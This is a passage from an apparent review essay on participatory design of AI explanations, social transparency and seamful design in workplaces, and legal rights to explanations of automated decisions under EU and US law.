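The Estonian workshop cost 2,000 euros in payments to participants and took about 34 hours of the researchers' time, not counting preparation and analysis. The card sessions cost $800 and took about 16 hours. Cards are therefore a cheap and quick way to learn which forms of explanation people in several occupations prefer. The day in Tartu showed that an explanation had to fit into the action plan, which card users might not have mentioned. Only the trials on the ward, which took the most work, showed that people had been wrong about what would help them.

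Elmqvist and colleagues conclude that early participation saves money later, because developers avoid building things that people reject. This is plausible for the glasses and the scoreboard, but the paper gives no cost figures and doesn't compare any project with a similar one run without participation. A short trial might also have been enough to show that workers disliked the glasses.

The finished designs are unlikely to transfer well to other settings. Hashmati and colleagues expect their general recommendations to be useful in other industries, but consider the interface itself specific to the pulp process. Weitz and colleagues warn that Estonians are unusually accustomed to digital government and that consultants elsewhere may have less time per client. However, the Estonian consultants, most of the card users, the pulp operators and the hospital's clinicians all wanted help deciding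 what to do next, despite working in different countries and occupations. They all act on a system's output, so this finding may not hold for the people the output is about.

None of the four projects tested its finished explanation against an alternative, and Elmqvist and colleagues report no such test for theirs. Participants often compared designs while making them, as the LEGO workers did with glasses and displays, but this showed which design they preferred, not which worked better. People can prefer one explanation and do better with another, as Szymanski and colleagues found with visual and written explanations. The Estonian consultants may well have been right to choose text, and this would be easy to check. Half of them could use the pop-ups and half the existing screen to explain the same prediction to clients, who would then say what it meant.

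Panigutti, Giannotti and Pedreschi (2023), in *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, built an interface that explained a clinical system's output and tried it with healthcare providers. They found evidence that the explanations increased trust in the system. The providers also criticised how the interaction worked, so the researchers redesigned the interface. The evidence about trust therefore concerns the first version, and more trust helps only when the system's advice is right.

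## How much say participants have

The consultants, nurses and pulp operators in the co-design projects shaped the systems' explanations. In most cases, others had already decided to build a system and what it would predict. Participants' say therefore depended on which decisions were still open when they joined, and on what happened when the organisers disagreed with them.

### Four degrees of participation

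In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described citizens' involvement in public planning as a ladder with eight rungs, rising from non-participation through token gestures to control by citizens. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) draws on this ladder and on nine traditions of research and design to define four degrees of participation in AI. Designers can consult people, for instance by having them rank options. They can include people in a discussion of options the designers have drawn up. They can collaborate with people on new proposals. Or participants can own the process, deciding both the procedure and the outcome.

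Applied to an explanation of the Austrian job-seeker score, the four degrees might look like this:

| Degree | What job-seekers could do | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Say which of two wordings of "low chances" is clearer | AMS |
| Include | Debate which facts from a list by AMS every job-seeker should get, such as the error rate | AMS, after hearing the arguments |
| Collaborate | Draft the explanation with AMS staff and add content that AMS had not planned, such as why sex counts | AMS and job-seekers jointly |
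| Own | Decide whether AMS scores people at all and, if so, what it must explain | Job-seekers |

The table pairs larger decisions with higher degrees of participation, but people can also have a lot of control over a small decision or a little influence on a large one. Delgado and colleagues ask separately why a project needs participation, what is open to decision, who takes part and in what form. Job-seekers could have complete control over the wording of a letter but no influence on the cut-off that triggers it. Merely being consulted about whether to build a score, while AMS could still drop the idea, might have mattered more to them. The citizens' juries deliberated, but could choose only among systems that the organisers had defined. Delgado and colleagues want designers to specify how much authority participants have over each decision, but do not claim that every project should aim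 for ownership.

### What projects leave open

Delgado and colleagues then applied the framework to 80 research papers on AI systems designed with some participation. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, which includes the explanations. Eight gave them input into the model, such as its features or decision thresholds, and eight involved them in order to shape the system's scope and purpose. None let them rule out AI. This last result is partly due to how the papers were selected. The search looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, so it would probably have missed a group that talked a developer out of building one.

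Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Of the 68 that collected people's preferences or values, for example through surveys, interviews or role-play, 57 did so only once. Three projects involved community members from beginning to end.

Twelve researchers and practitioners who had written some of these papers explained in interviews why they had not given participants more say. In companies, management targets determined what was open to discussion. Academics had to publish quickly and find money for students, which left little time to get to know a community. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was "better than nothing". Another regretted starting with the people who were easiest to contact, because this left out those the system was supposed to benefit. The interviewees had chosen participatory methods, so other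 developers probably do less.

A survey of practitioners supports that guess. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, asked 130 people who work on AI about one system each. Of these, 58 per cent had involved typical end users. Although 32 per cent said that the system affected people who did not use it, only 11 per cent had involved such people. Similarly, 28 per cent said that it affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public. The most common methods were prototype and usability tests, which come late in development. In ten longer interviews, nobody reported setting a system's objectives with users or other affected people. Most respondents came from a paid survey platform that could not filter for AI practitioners, so Kallina and colleagues had to rely on what people said about their experience. The exact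 percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gaps are wide.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) similarly concludes from a review of other studies that companies usually hear from end users through intermediaries such as user researchers, and after they have decided on the core features.

A newer catalogue records deeper participation than the earlier review of 80 projects, but its entry criteria were stricter. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects worldwide and classed 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and only 6 as public consultation. Participants helped to formulate the problem in 85 projects and to develop the model in 9. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and excluded those that merely tested a product with users. Most projects in the earlier review might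 not have qualified. The catalogue also relies on what organisations publish about themselves, mainly in English and German, and Mushkani warns against reading it as a census. It is evidence that deeper participation exists in dozens of projects, but not of how common it is.

### The charge of participation-washing

Calling a two-hour session participatory may help its organisers more than the session helps its participants. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) drew on the history of participation in other fields to develop the criticism in *Power to the People?*. The evidence for the argument's three premises varies in strength.

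One premise of Sloane and colleagues' argument is that participation is work, often unpaid. They include people who label images, web users who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human, and staff who smooth over a system's errors. Much of this work improves someone else's product without the workers' consent. The premise fits the design of explanations less well, since the organisers paid the Estonian consultants and the workers who tried the cards. The pulp operators fit it better, because their corrections would also have helped train the model.

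Another premise is that people participate after the main decisions have been made. Sloane and colleagues describe how some cities began to require workshops before approving building projects, and how experts could hold these workshops and ignore the results. In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) make the same criticism of participation in AI, which may do little more than ease the introduction of a finished system. The counts by Delgado and colleagues and by Kallina and colleagues make this the best-supported part of the argument.

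The remaining premise is that participation lends legitimacy to systems that participants could not refuse. Birhane and colleagues give the example of British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which worked through local chiefs and so claimed a popular basis for rules that local people could not reject. They also quote Arnstein, who wrote that participation without a shift in power lets the powerful claim that they considered all sides.

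For AI, the evidence on this point is thinner. The practitioners surveyed by Kallina and colleagues most often said that they involved people to understand their needs (58 per cent). Fewer did so to meet legal requirements (28 per cent) or to increase public trust (14 per cent). By their own account, few developers involve people to shield themselves from criticism. But a workshop can make a system look accepted even if its organisers did not intend that, and one interviewee described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Neither Sloane and colleagues nor Birhane and colleagues measure whether the public accepts a system more readily after hearing that affected people helped to design it.

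If all three premises hold, participation can leave people worse off than not taking part, because they have given their time, changed little, and had their involvement used as evidence for a system they may oppose.

Explanations are especially open to this charge, because a request to help explain a system takes the system for granted. Most of the groups that discussed the Austrian score with the help of printed sheets rejected it. If AMS had instead asked the same groups to improve the sheets, they could have made them shorter and clearer, and AMS could have announced that job-seekers had co-designed its explanations. The result would not have shown the groups' opposition to scoring. Job-seekers also could not have ignored the score, as the firewall analysts ignored recommendations they considered unfair, because their counsellors would still have seen it.

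But a good explanation can also help people object, as the sheets did for the social counsellor who turned against the score after reading them. Job-seekers who opposed the system might therefore have had good reason to work on the sheets, provided they could decide what went into them. If AMS had asked them only about wording, it could have left out the facts most likely to provoke opposition.

### Replies to the charge

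Even brief consultation catches errors. In a single round of interviews, a clinician warned the hospital team about advice that nobody could act on. An interviewee in the study by Delgado and colleagues argued that getting 80 per cent closer to a goal was already a win. Delgado and colleagues reply that some participation is worse than none, for example when a token exercise replaces a more serious one. Both can be right, because catching errors is a good reason to consult people but doesn't justify calling the result participatory. A company that invites people to a usability test and tells them which decisions are final gets the same corrections without claiming their support.

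Deeper participation takes a lot of time and money, according to *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a review of 37 projects and interviews with five AI researchers. Funders were reluctant to pay for such work, and senior researchers had to spend time finding a problem of the right size for a student. One researcher left out a group of affected people because the legal and ethical approvals could have added years. Three of the five researchers said the algorithms they had built for non-profit organisations were no longer in use, though some partners still gained funding or better data collection.

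Scale also makes participation harder. A language model intended for almost any purpose has too many users for any community to shape it much, a limit that researchers quoted by Lupetti and colleagues call a "participatory ceiling". This is a weaker reason to restrict people's say over explanations than over models. An employment agency that bought such a model could not let job-seekers redesign it, but it could still let them decide what the agency's letters must explain.

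Participants may also fail to represent the people affected. Birhane and colleagues observe that invitations never reach everyone and usually miss people with little time, low literacy or few contacts. All five researchers interviewed by Kim, Balloli and colleagues relied heavily on personal networks. One also contacted strangers, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Broad recruitment has a drawback too. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops on AI agents, each with new participants. This brought in more voices, but the people who had built models of imagined agents in the first two workshops were absent when experts judged the models in the third.

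Some designers use substitutes to avoid having to recruit participants. In the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, teachers stood in for children, actors stood in for patients, and models trained on people's choices voted on their behalf. In one such project, participants' priorities changed while they were still comparing options, and a researcher likened the task to "trying to hit a moving target". A model trained on their early answers would have represented views they no longer held.

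A dozen volunteers represent job-seekers poorly, which is a strong argument against letting them decide on a national scoring system. But developers represent job-seekers even less, so this gives little reason to leave the decision to them. Birhane and colleagues conclude that participation organised by private bodies cannot replace democratic institutions, especially where the state uses its power to compel people. In Austria, the data protection authority prohibited the score.

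Finally, somebody with the necessary knowledge must be responsible for safety. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi et al., 2025) describes how traditional participatory design divides decisions. The project leader has a large say in the aims, the team and the budget, designers make the technical choices, and specialists decide questions in their own field. Lay participants influence the rest by trying prototypes. This division makes sense for explanations. Job-seekers can judge what they need to know, but a statistician has to check that the explanation is true of the model. The Estonian consultants, for example, wrote an explanation containing a cause that their system could not have learned.

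Expertise is a less convincing reason to deny people a say over whether to use a system at all, because refusing a system does not force experts to release anything unsafe. Refusal can still cause harm. If a ward rejected a robot that detects falls, staff might take longer to find some patients who had fallen. Participants who could refuse a system would need to hear about such risks from experts, but experts should not be their only source.

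### Payment, timing and the power to stop

Most critics want to repair participation rather than give it up. Sloane and colleagues propose that companies ask for consent before using people's labour to improve a system, let people opt out, and pay those who agree. Kim, Balloli and colleagues would also pay the organisations that find and support participants, because their staff spend time on the project too. In *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), a workshop participant said that monthly meetings were possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Money can therefore affect who takes part, and the people who cannot afford to take an afternoon off are often those whom welfare or employment systems score.

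Paying participants does not give them more influence, and it could make an exercise look fairer than it is. Their influence depends more on when they join. Mushkani and colleagues want affected people to join when the project team defines the problem, draws up a first list of risks and plans the participation itself. For an explanation of a job-seeker's score, this would mean asking job-seekers what they need to know before anyone chooses the model. The hospital team heard its users' questions only after the company had picked the model.

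Organisers can also be more open about what participation changed. Mushkani's catalogue treats a claim of participation as insufficiently documented unless it specifies the project stage, the groups involved, the decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions. To meet this standard, an agency that consulted job-seekers only about wording would have to say so.

The most far-reaching proposal is to let participants stop a project. Mushkani and colleagues recommend that communities have veto rights and shared checkpoints throughout a system's life. They based this on a literature review and four workshops with 20 people (nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates). They did not test a veto in a real project, and a working version would need rules on who may use it, when, and whether the organisation can try again later. Birhane and colleagues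 suggest that organisers ask themselves how participants can question whether a tool should exist, and whether participants can refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their community.

Of the cases in these sources, Māori speakers in New Zealand came closest to having a working veto. In 2018 they recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition and other language tools. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, and insisted that Māori people should build any technology based on them and be the main beneficiaries. Birhane and colleagues present this as participation that includes the right to refuse. The refusal worked because the community controlled something that developers needed. Austrian job-seekers could not withhold their records in the same way, because AMS already held them. A veto for them would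 have required a law or a binding promise from the agency.

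## Explaining the organisation around the model

A counsellor who doubts a score needs to know who is allowed to overrule it, what happened to clients whose counsellors overruled their scores, and in which kinds of case colleagues have found the scores wrong. Like the questions people asked about intentions and responsibility, these are about the organisation around the model.

In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) want explainable AI to cover both a system and the people who work with it. They define an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and some of these answers lie outside the algorithm. For example, a face-recognition system may misclassify women of colour more often than other people because of who appeared in its training data.

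The definition is broad enough to cover two different questions. A seller may ask why a tool recommended a price, or why she should accept it. Her colleagues' experience can help her decide whether to accept the price, but it doesn't explain how the tool calculated it.

### Who did what, when and why

Social transparency, which the firewall analysts had asked for, means attaching a record to an AI output that shows who did what with it, when and why. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) arrived at these four questions through workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies, who drew mock-ups of AI tools and discussed what they would want to know about other users. "What" covers whether a colleague accepted the advice and how the case turned out. "Why" is a comment in the colleague's own words, because participants thought this would preserve the nuances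 of a decision.

The researchers then interviewed 29 people from six companies for about an hour each. Eight were sellers, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare, for instance as designers, data scientists or security analysts. Each participant played a seller who had to quote a client a price for access-management software. The interviewer revealed the screen in stages, starting with the AI's recommended price of $100 and the factors behind it, such as the cost price and the seller's sales quota. Participants named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.

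Participants next saw a summary of how many colleagues had received the recommendation and how many had sold at that price. They then read about three colleagues' past decisions, each with a name, job title, photo, date, outcome and comment. One colleague, a director called Jess, had sold at a loss to keep a customer whose budget had shrunk during the pandemic. Finally, participants gave their final price and confidence.

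Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price, and the average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Participants ranked "what" and "why" almost equally as the most useful information, well ahead of "who" and "when".

The results show that people use such information, but not that it leads to better prices. The researchers had written the colleagues' stories, and Jess's discount encouraged a lower price. No real client could accept or refuse an offer, so the answers could not be checked against a right price. The prices moved closer together (their standard deviation fell from $57 to $16), which could mean that participants had learned the same useful facts or that they were copying the same people. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings formative, meaning that they should guide further design and are not a test of whether it works.

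The interviews explain why colleagues' decisions matter so much to people whose employers require them to use an AI system. Participants said that they would learn from the records about things the model did not take into account, such as a client's peculiarities. They also valued the records as permission to disagree with the system. One security analyst said that people were afraid of making mistakes, and that knowing a colleague had done something similar "distributes the risk". Even an accurate feature attribution cannot offer this protection.

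### A year in radiation oncology

Most of the evidence for social transparency comes from people's reactions to imagined situations. An exception is *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026). It followed a commercial system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients through its first year of routine use at a five-site North American hospital group. The 42 participants were oncologists, medical physicists, administrators and the dosimetrists who draw up the treatment plans. Planning became 15 per cent faster, but after a few months some staff noticed that they were accepting plans without knowing why the system had suggested them.

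After staff asked for a remedy, the researchers added a panel that showed who had done what with earlier plans, when and why. Only clinicians could see these records, and they could hide their names. The hospital kept the records separate from its data on staff performance.

Clinicians said the panel helped them judge when not to rely on the system. For example, a foreign patient's visa might limit the choice of treatment. The system could not account for this, but a colleague would mention it in a note on a similar case. Some said that seeing colleagues override the system reminded them to check plans they would otherwise have approved quickly.

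These are clinicians' own accounts, given to the researchers who added the panel, and there was no comparison group without it. The study is still stronger evidence than the pricing scenario, because the participants had real patients and used the records for months. Ehsan and colleagues think the panel interrupted the habit of quick approval but could not by itself stop staff from losing skills.

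### Finding the gaps before users do

Seamful design can start from the developers' own assumptions before anyone uses a system, whereas colleagues' records accumulate only once people are using it. In *Seamful XAI* (2022), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues define a seam as a mismatch between what a system's designers assumed and the conditions in which people use it. The idea comes from research on computers embedded in everyday surroundings. A common example is a map of a home's Wi-Fi that marks weak spots so that people can avoid them.

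The researchers developed their main example with six loan officers. In it, Nadia, a senior loan officer, uses a system that recommends whether to grant loans. It rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers, and nothing looks suspicious in its list of the factors behind the decision. But the developers last updated the system in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew the system still used the old limit, she could ask for a manual review.

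The design process is meant to find such mismatches in three steps:

1. The team lists what could go wrong in use. In this case, the system might reject a good customer and the officer might go along with it.
2. Team members ask what they could do to make this happen, and look for answers at each of six stages, from collecting data to maintaining the system. One answer would be to leave the system alone when the lending rules change. They write the seam down as an expectation ("the 2020 limit still applies") and a reality ("applicants may now have five loans").
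3. They decide which seams to show. A seam qualifies if it helps the user act on the recommendation, justify rejecting it, or adapt it to a purpose of their own. The outdated limit qualifies because it gives Nadia grounds to reject the recommendation. The team can hide seams that do none of these things, so that users do not have to read endless warnings.

Ehsan and colleagues tried the process with 43 people in sessions of about an hour. Five were loan officers, and the others were mostly researchers, designers, data scientists and product managers. Only one already knew anything about seamful design. After a demonstration with sample breakdowns and seams, participants worked on the loan scenario and wrote down 85 seams. They chose to show 47, of which 35 concerned the period after release, including conflicting reports from credit bureaus and updates that do not keep up with policy.

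Participants liked the process, and all of them could apply it to a product from their own field. One described an airline pricing model built on data from before the pandemic, and said that travel agents who knew this would not have trusted it blindly or rejected it completely. But the researchers did not test whether the seams helped loan officers decide, and they call this study formative too. Participants wanted to know how many decisions each seam affected and what a user should do about it.

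The process also leaves Ahmed out. The researchers wanted seams that would help the loan officer, so Ahmed would learn about the outdated limit only if Nadia told him. It would be better for both of them if the bank corrected the limit. Ehsan and colleagues see the list of seams partly as a list of faults to fix, and recommend showing users the faults that developers cannot fix in time, for instance because an update needs regulatory approval. A bank under pressure might still warn users instead of fixing a fault because a warning is cheaper.

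### Privacy, conformity and the work of keeping records

Participants in the pricing study worried about who would see the records and what those people could do with them. Salespeople mostly accepted full visibility, while many people from healthcare and government services objected to showing names and photos. One security analyst warned that the records would be harmful in "organizations that love to surveil people". The hospital's safeguards addressed this worry, but they work only as long as management respects them. Staff there had used the records to argue that each shift needed two physicists, and managers with access could use them to argue for one.

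People also rely less on AI when others can see how much they rely on it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 online workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's rating affected who would be invited back at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent for the others, and were less accurate (76.4 per cent against 79.1 per cent).

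The workers had reason to be cautious. When Almog later had some of them rate each other, they penalised a colleague slightly more for adopting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants used the AI less and performed worse when their AI use was reviewed, even though the only reviewer was a researcher with no influence on their pay.

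Neither experiment tested social transparency, which shows colleagues decisions and the reasons for them, but both support keeping the records away from anyone who evaluates staff, as the hospital did. Removing names from the screen is not enough if a manager can still look up who wrote each entry.

People can also give too much weight to their colleagues' choices. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed American adults answers written by Google's AI search feature, some with a randomly chosen percentage of "users who found this helpful". Participants trusted answers with low percentages (5 to 35) less than answers with high ones (65 to 95). A text explaining how the search feature worked had no effect on average trust. The experiment measured trust in answers on public issues, not decisions at work, but it suggests that a bare count of colleagues who accepted or rejected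 a recommendation could easily mislead people.

Comments and outcomes give people more to judge by than a count, but they do not remove the risk of conformity. Suppose one counsellor overrides a score for a certain kind of client, and nine colleagues read her comment and do the same. The next counsellor will see ten overrides, although only one person made an independent judgement. A human resources manager in the pricing study thought conformity would be especially harmful in hiring. Clinicians at the hospital felt that their habit of challenging each other protected them enough, but workplaces where junior staff rarely contradict a director may lack that protection.

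People who write comments rarely benefit from them, and a designer who worked with oncologists said the doctors were too busy to give feedback to a system ("they're giving you work for free"). If many people do contribute, users need help finding the relevant comments and recognising those written before a change to the model. Comments can also reveal confidential details about clients. An organisation that wants useful comments therefore has to set aside time for writing and checking them, which reduces whatever time the AI system saves.

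Another weakness of seamful design is that the organisation decides what users may know about its system's faults. Ehsan and Riedl's paper on pitfalls recommends explanations that reveal what improves understanding and conceal what distracts. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that no system reveals everything, so a designer always has to choose what to conceal. But a company could find a seam distracting because it is embarrassing. One participant in the loan study expected the product team's sales strategy to conflict with the ethics team's aims and asked, "who wins out?"

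Participants suggested that teams agree on their goals beforehand. That would prevent quarrels but would not protect users, especially since Ehsan and colleagues suggest ranking seams by their fit with business goals as one way to shorten a long list. A bank might then hide the outdated loan limit because showing it would lead to more manual reviews, and Nadia would have no way to find out. Loan officers would be better protected if they helped choose the seams, which the process allows, and could see the full list on request.

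### Language models that users cannot inspect

These methods may matter more for language models, because explanations of the model itself are harder to get. Ehsan and Riedl point out that companies run the best-known chatbots on their own servers, where users cannot examine the model's internal values. Users can examine models with downloadable weights, but most people would not understand the raw numbers. Ehsan and Riedl ask how knowing what activates neuron 2142 would benefit a pupil who wanted help with his homework.

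Social transparency needs no access to the model, since people can attach a record to any output. This answers part of an objection in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which doubts that human-centred reforms can rescue explainable AI without replacing its flawed framework. The objection is strong where colleagues' comments appear beside a technical explanation that misdescribes the model, because the comments do not correct it. It is weaker where there is no technical explanation and the comments only help a user decide whether to rely on the output.

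However, the records worked in the pricing scenario partly because the tool did the same thing each time, so sellers could compare one recommended price with another. Employees ask a chatbot for many different things in their own words, and it may answer the same question differently on another day, so a colleague's verdict on one answer is a poor guide to the next. Records for a chatbot would probably be more useful if they described types of task, for example by showing how often colleagues found invented clauses in its summaries of contracts.

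Ehsan and Riedl give an example of what such a record might contain. When they asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise one of their own papers, it invented the authors' names and described a framework with three dimensions instead of two. Even Ehsan almost overlooked the extra dimension. A colleague who read a note about this would know to check summaries against the original. The pupil would be less likely to see such a note, because he uses the chatbot on his own and belongs to no organisation that keeps these records.

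Seams are easier to transfer to language models, since developers can say what data a model lacks or which tasks it does badly without explaining how it works. *PatchLens* observes that designers have so far looked for seams in how organisations deploy AI, not inside the models. A company that buys a language model also knows its own deployment better than it knows the model. It can tell its staff which documents the assistant can search, when they were last updated, and whom to ask when an answer looks wrong.

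## Explanations for people who want to challenge a decision

An employee who doubts an AI system's advice can often check or ignore it, but a decision subject has no such choice. Ahmed, the customer in the example of the outdated loan limit, is refused the loan whatever he thinks of the recommendation. An explanation should show him whether the decision was wrong or unfair, what could change it, and how to have it reviewed. All three affect contestability, the degree to which a person can effectively challenge a decision and have it reviewed.

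Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people spot faulty decisions by showing them a mix of sound decisions and faulty ones, such as those based on an incorrect record or the applicant's sex. If people who receive an explanation object to 70 per cent of the faulty decisions and 20 per cent of the sound ones, they can tell the two apart. Comparing them with a group that received no explanation would show how much the explanation helped. If they object to 70 per cent of both, the explanation may only have made them suspicious.

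Researchers can test whether an explanation shows what could change a decision by asking people what they would do next, then running the system again with that change. A harder test is to follow people who made the change and count how many succeed when they reapply.

The simplest measure for review is the share of people who know where to object and by when. An organisation can also count how many people with good grounds objected, how long their reviews took, and how many wrong decisions the reviewers corrected. The number of successful objections is hard to interpret without these other measures, because a low number could mean that the decisions were good, that the reviewers were timid, or that nobody understood the letters.

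### Automated decisions under the GDPR

EU law already gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions made about them. The relevant GDPR articles, quoted in the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concern decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to such decisions unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

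Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people when they use automated decision-making, to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to describe its significance and likely consequences. The first duty matters to people such as blind job-seekers who could only infer that software had rejected them.

The CJEU ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox. Without this ruling, companies that calculate scores could have easily avoided the GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, since they rarely make the final decision.

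For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, in the GDPR's non-binding preamble. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) trace the dispute in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*. Some scholars derived the right by reading Article 22 together with Articles 13 to 15, while others doubted that it existed or would be useful. Edwards and Veale warned of an "illusion of a legal right", in which organisations could keep making poor automated decisions as long as they supplied some explanation, even one that nobody could use to challenge the outcome. Bayamlıoğlu argued that the right to contest should come first and that explanations should be judged by how much they contribute to it.

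### A refused phone contract

In a judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU came close to Bayamlıoğlu's position. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough.

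The company had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, and had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court found this insufficient in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the company had complied. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert. In the expert's view, CK needed the data about her that the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

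The CJEU ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and how it led to the result in their case. The right exists so that they can express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

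The court did not adopt the expert's list as a general standard. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. By this reasoning, the published regression formula for the Austrian job-seeker score would not have adequately explained the score to a job-seeker. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court left the Viennese judges to decide whether it would be enough for CK.

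CK was refused despite a good score. Under the judgment, she can demand the credit profile the operator actually relied on, and the company must explain why that profile differed from the score it sent her. Her separate right of access to her personal data lets her check that the data are correct.

The case also shows that a right may be of little use in practice. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, which returned the case to the Vienna court. Measured by review time, contestability was poor, and few people would go to such trouble over a phone contract.

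### The AI Act's wider right and its dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III covers AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

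Article 86 of the EU AI Act would help a job-seeker whose counsellor had looked at an AI system's score before refusing her a course. She could ask what part the score played, and the agency could not refuse to explain on the grounds that the counsellor had made the decision. But the article gives her no right to have the decision reviewed, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

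The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, the classification rules and the main obligations, including human oversight, now apply from 2 December 2027. The regulation did not amend Article 86, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general date has not changed.

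It is less clear how people can use Article 86 before December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until they do. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that legislators would have delayed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

The European Parliament and Council kept a rule that exempts systems from the Act if they are already in use when the high-risk obligations start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems have not changed. A private lender that leaves an old scoring system unchanged may therefore never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86, although it may still owe them one under the GDPR.

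The GDPR may change too. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi also reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise text among the member states had dropped the weakening of Article 22. The member states agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

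### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have to explain refusals whether or not they use AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit or takes another adverse action to give the applicant a statement of reasons, with its decision or on request. According to *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the statement must be specific, contain the principal reasons, and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation sets no fixed number of reasons.

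According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, a lender cannot explain a decision against an applicant just by referring to its internal standards or saying that the applicant scored too low. However, it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of the clearer "too short a period of residence".

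This standard is lower than the CJEU's. An applicant who reads only "length of residence" may not know what to do about it, but she can see that the lender considered it and can object if the lender's records are wrong. A lender that does not send the reasons with the refusal must tell her that she can ask for them. An applicant who does not know her rights may find that notice more useful than a right to a better explanation that she never hears about.

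### Counterfactuals as evidence and as advice

Counterfactual explanations suit these legal duties fairly well. They are short, they compare the decision with the one the person hoped for, and they do not require the organisation to publish a formula. A regulator can also check one by changing the input and running the system again. Counterfactuals fit the American duty less closely, because they can omit a principal reason. The invented electrician's age, for example, lowered her score but did not appear in the counterfactual.

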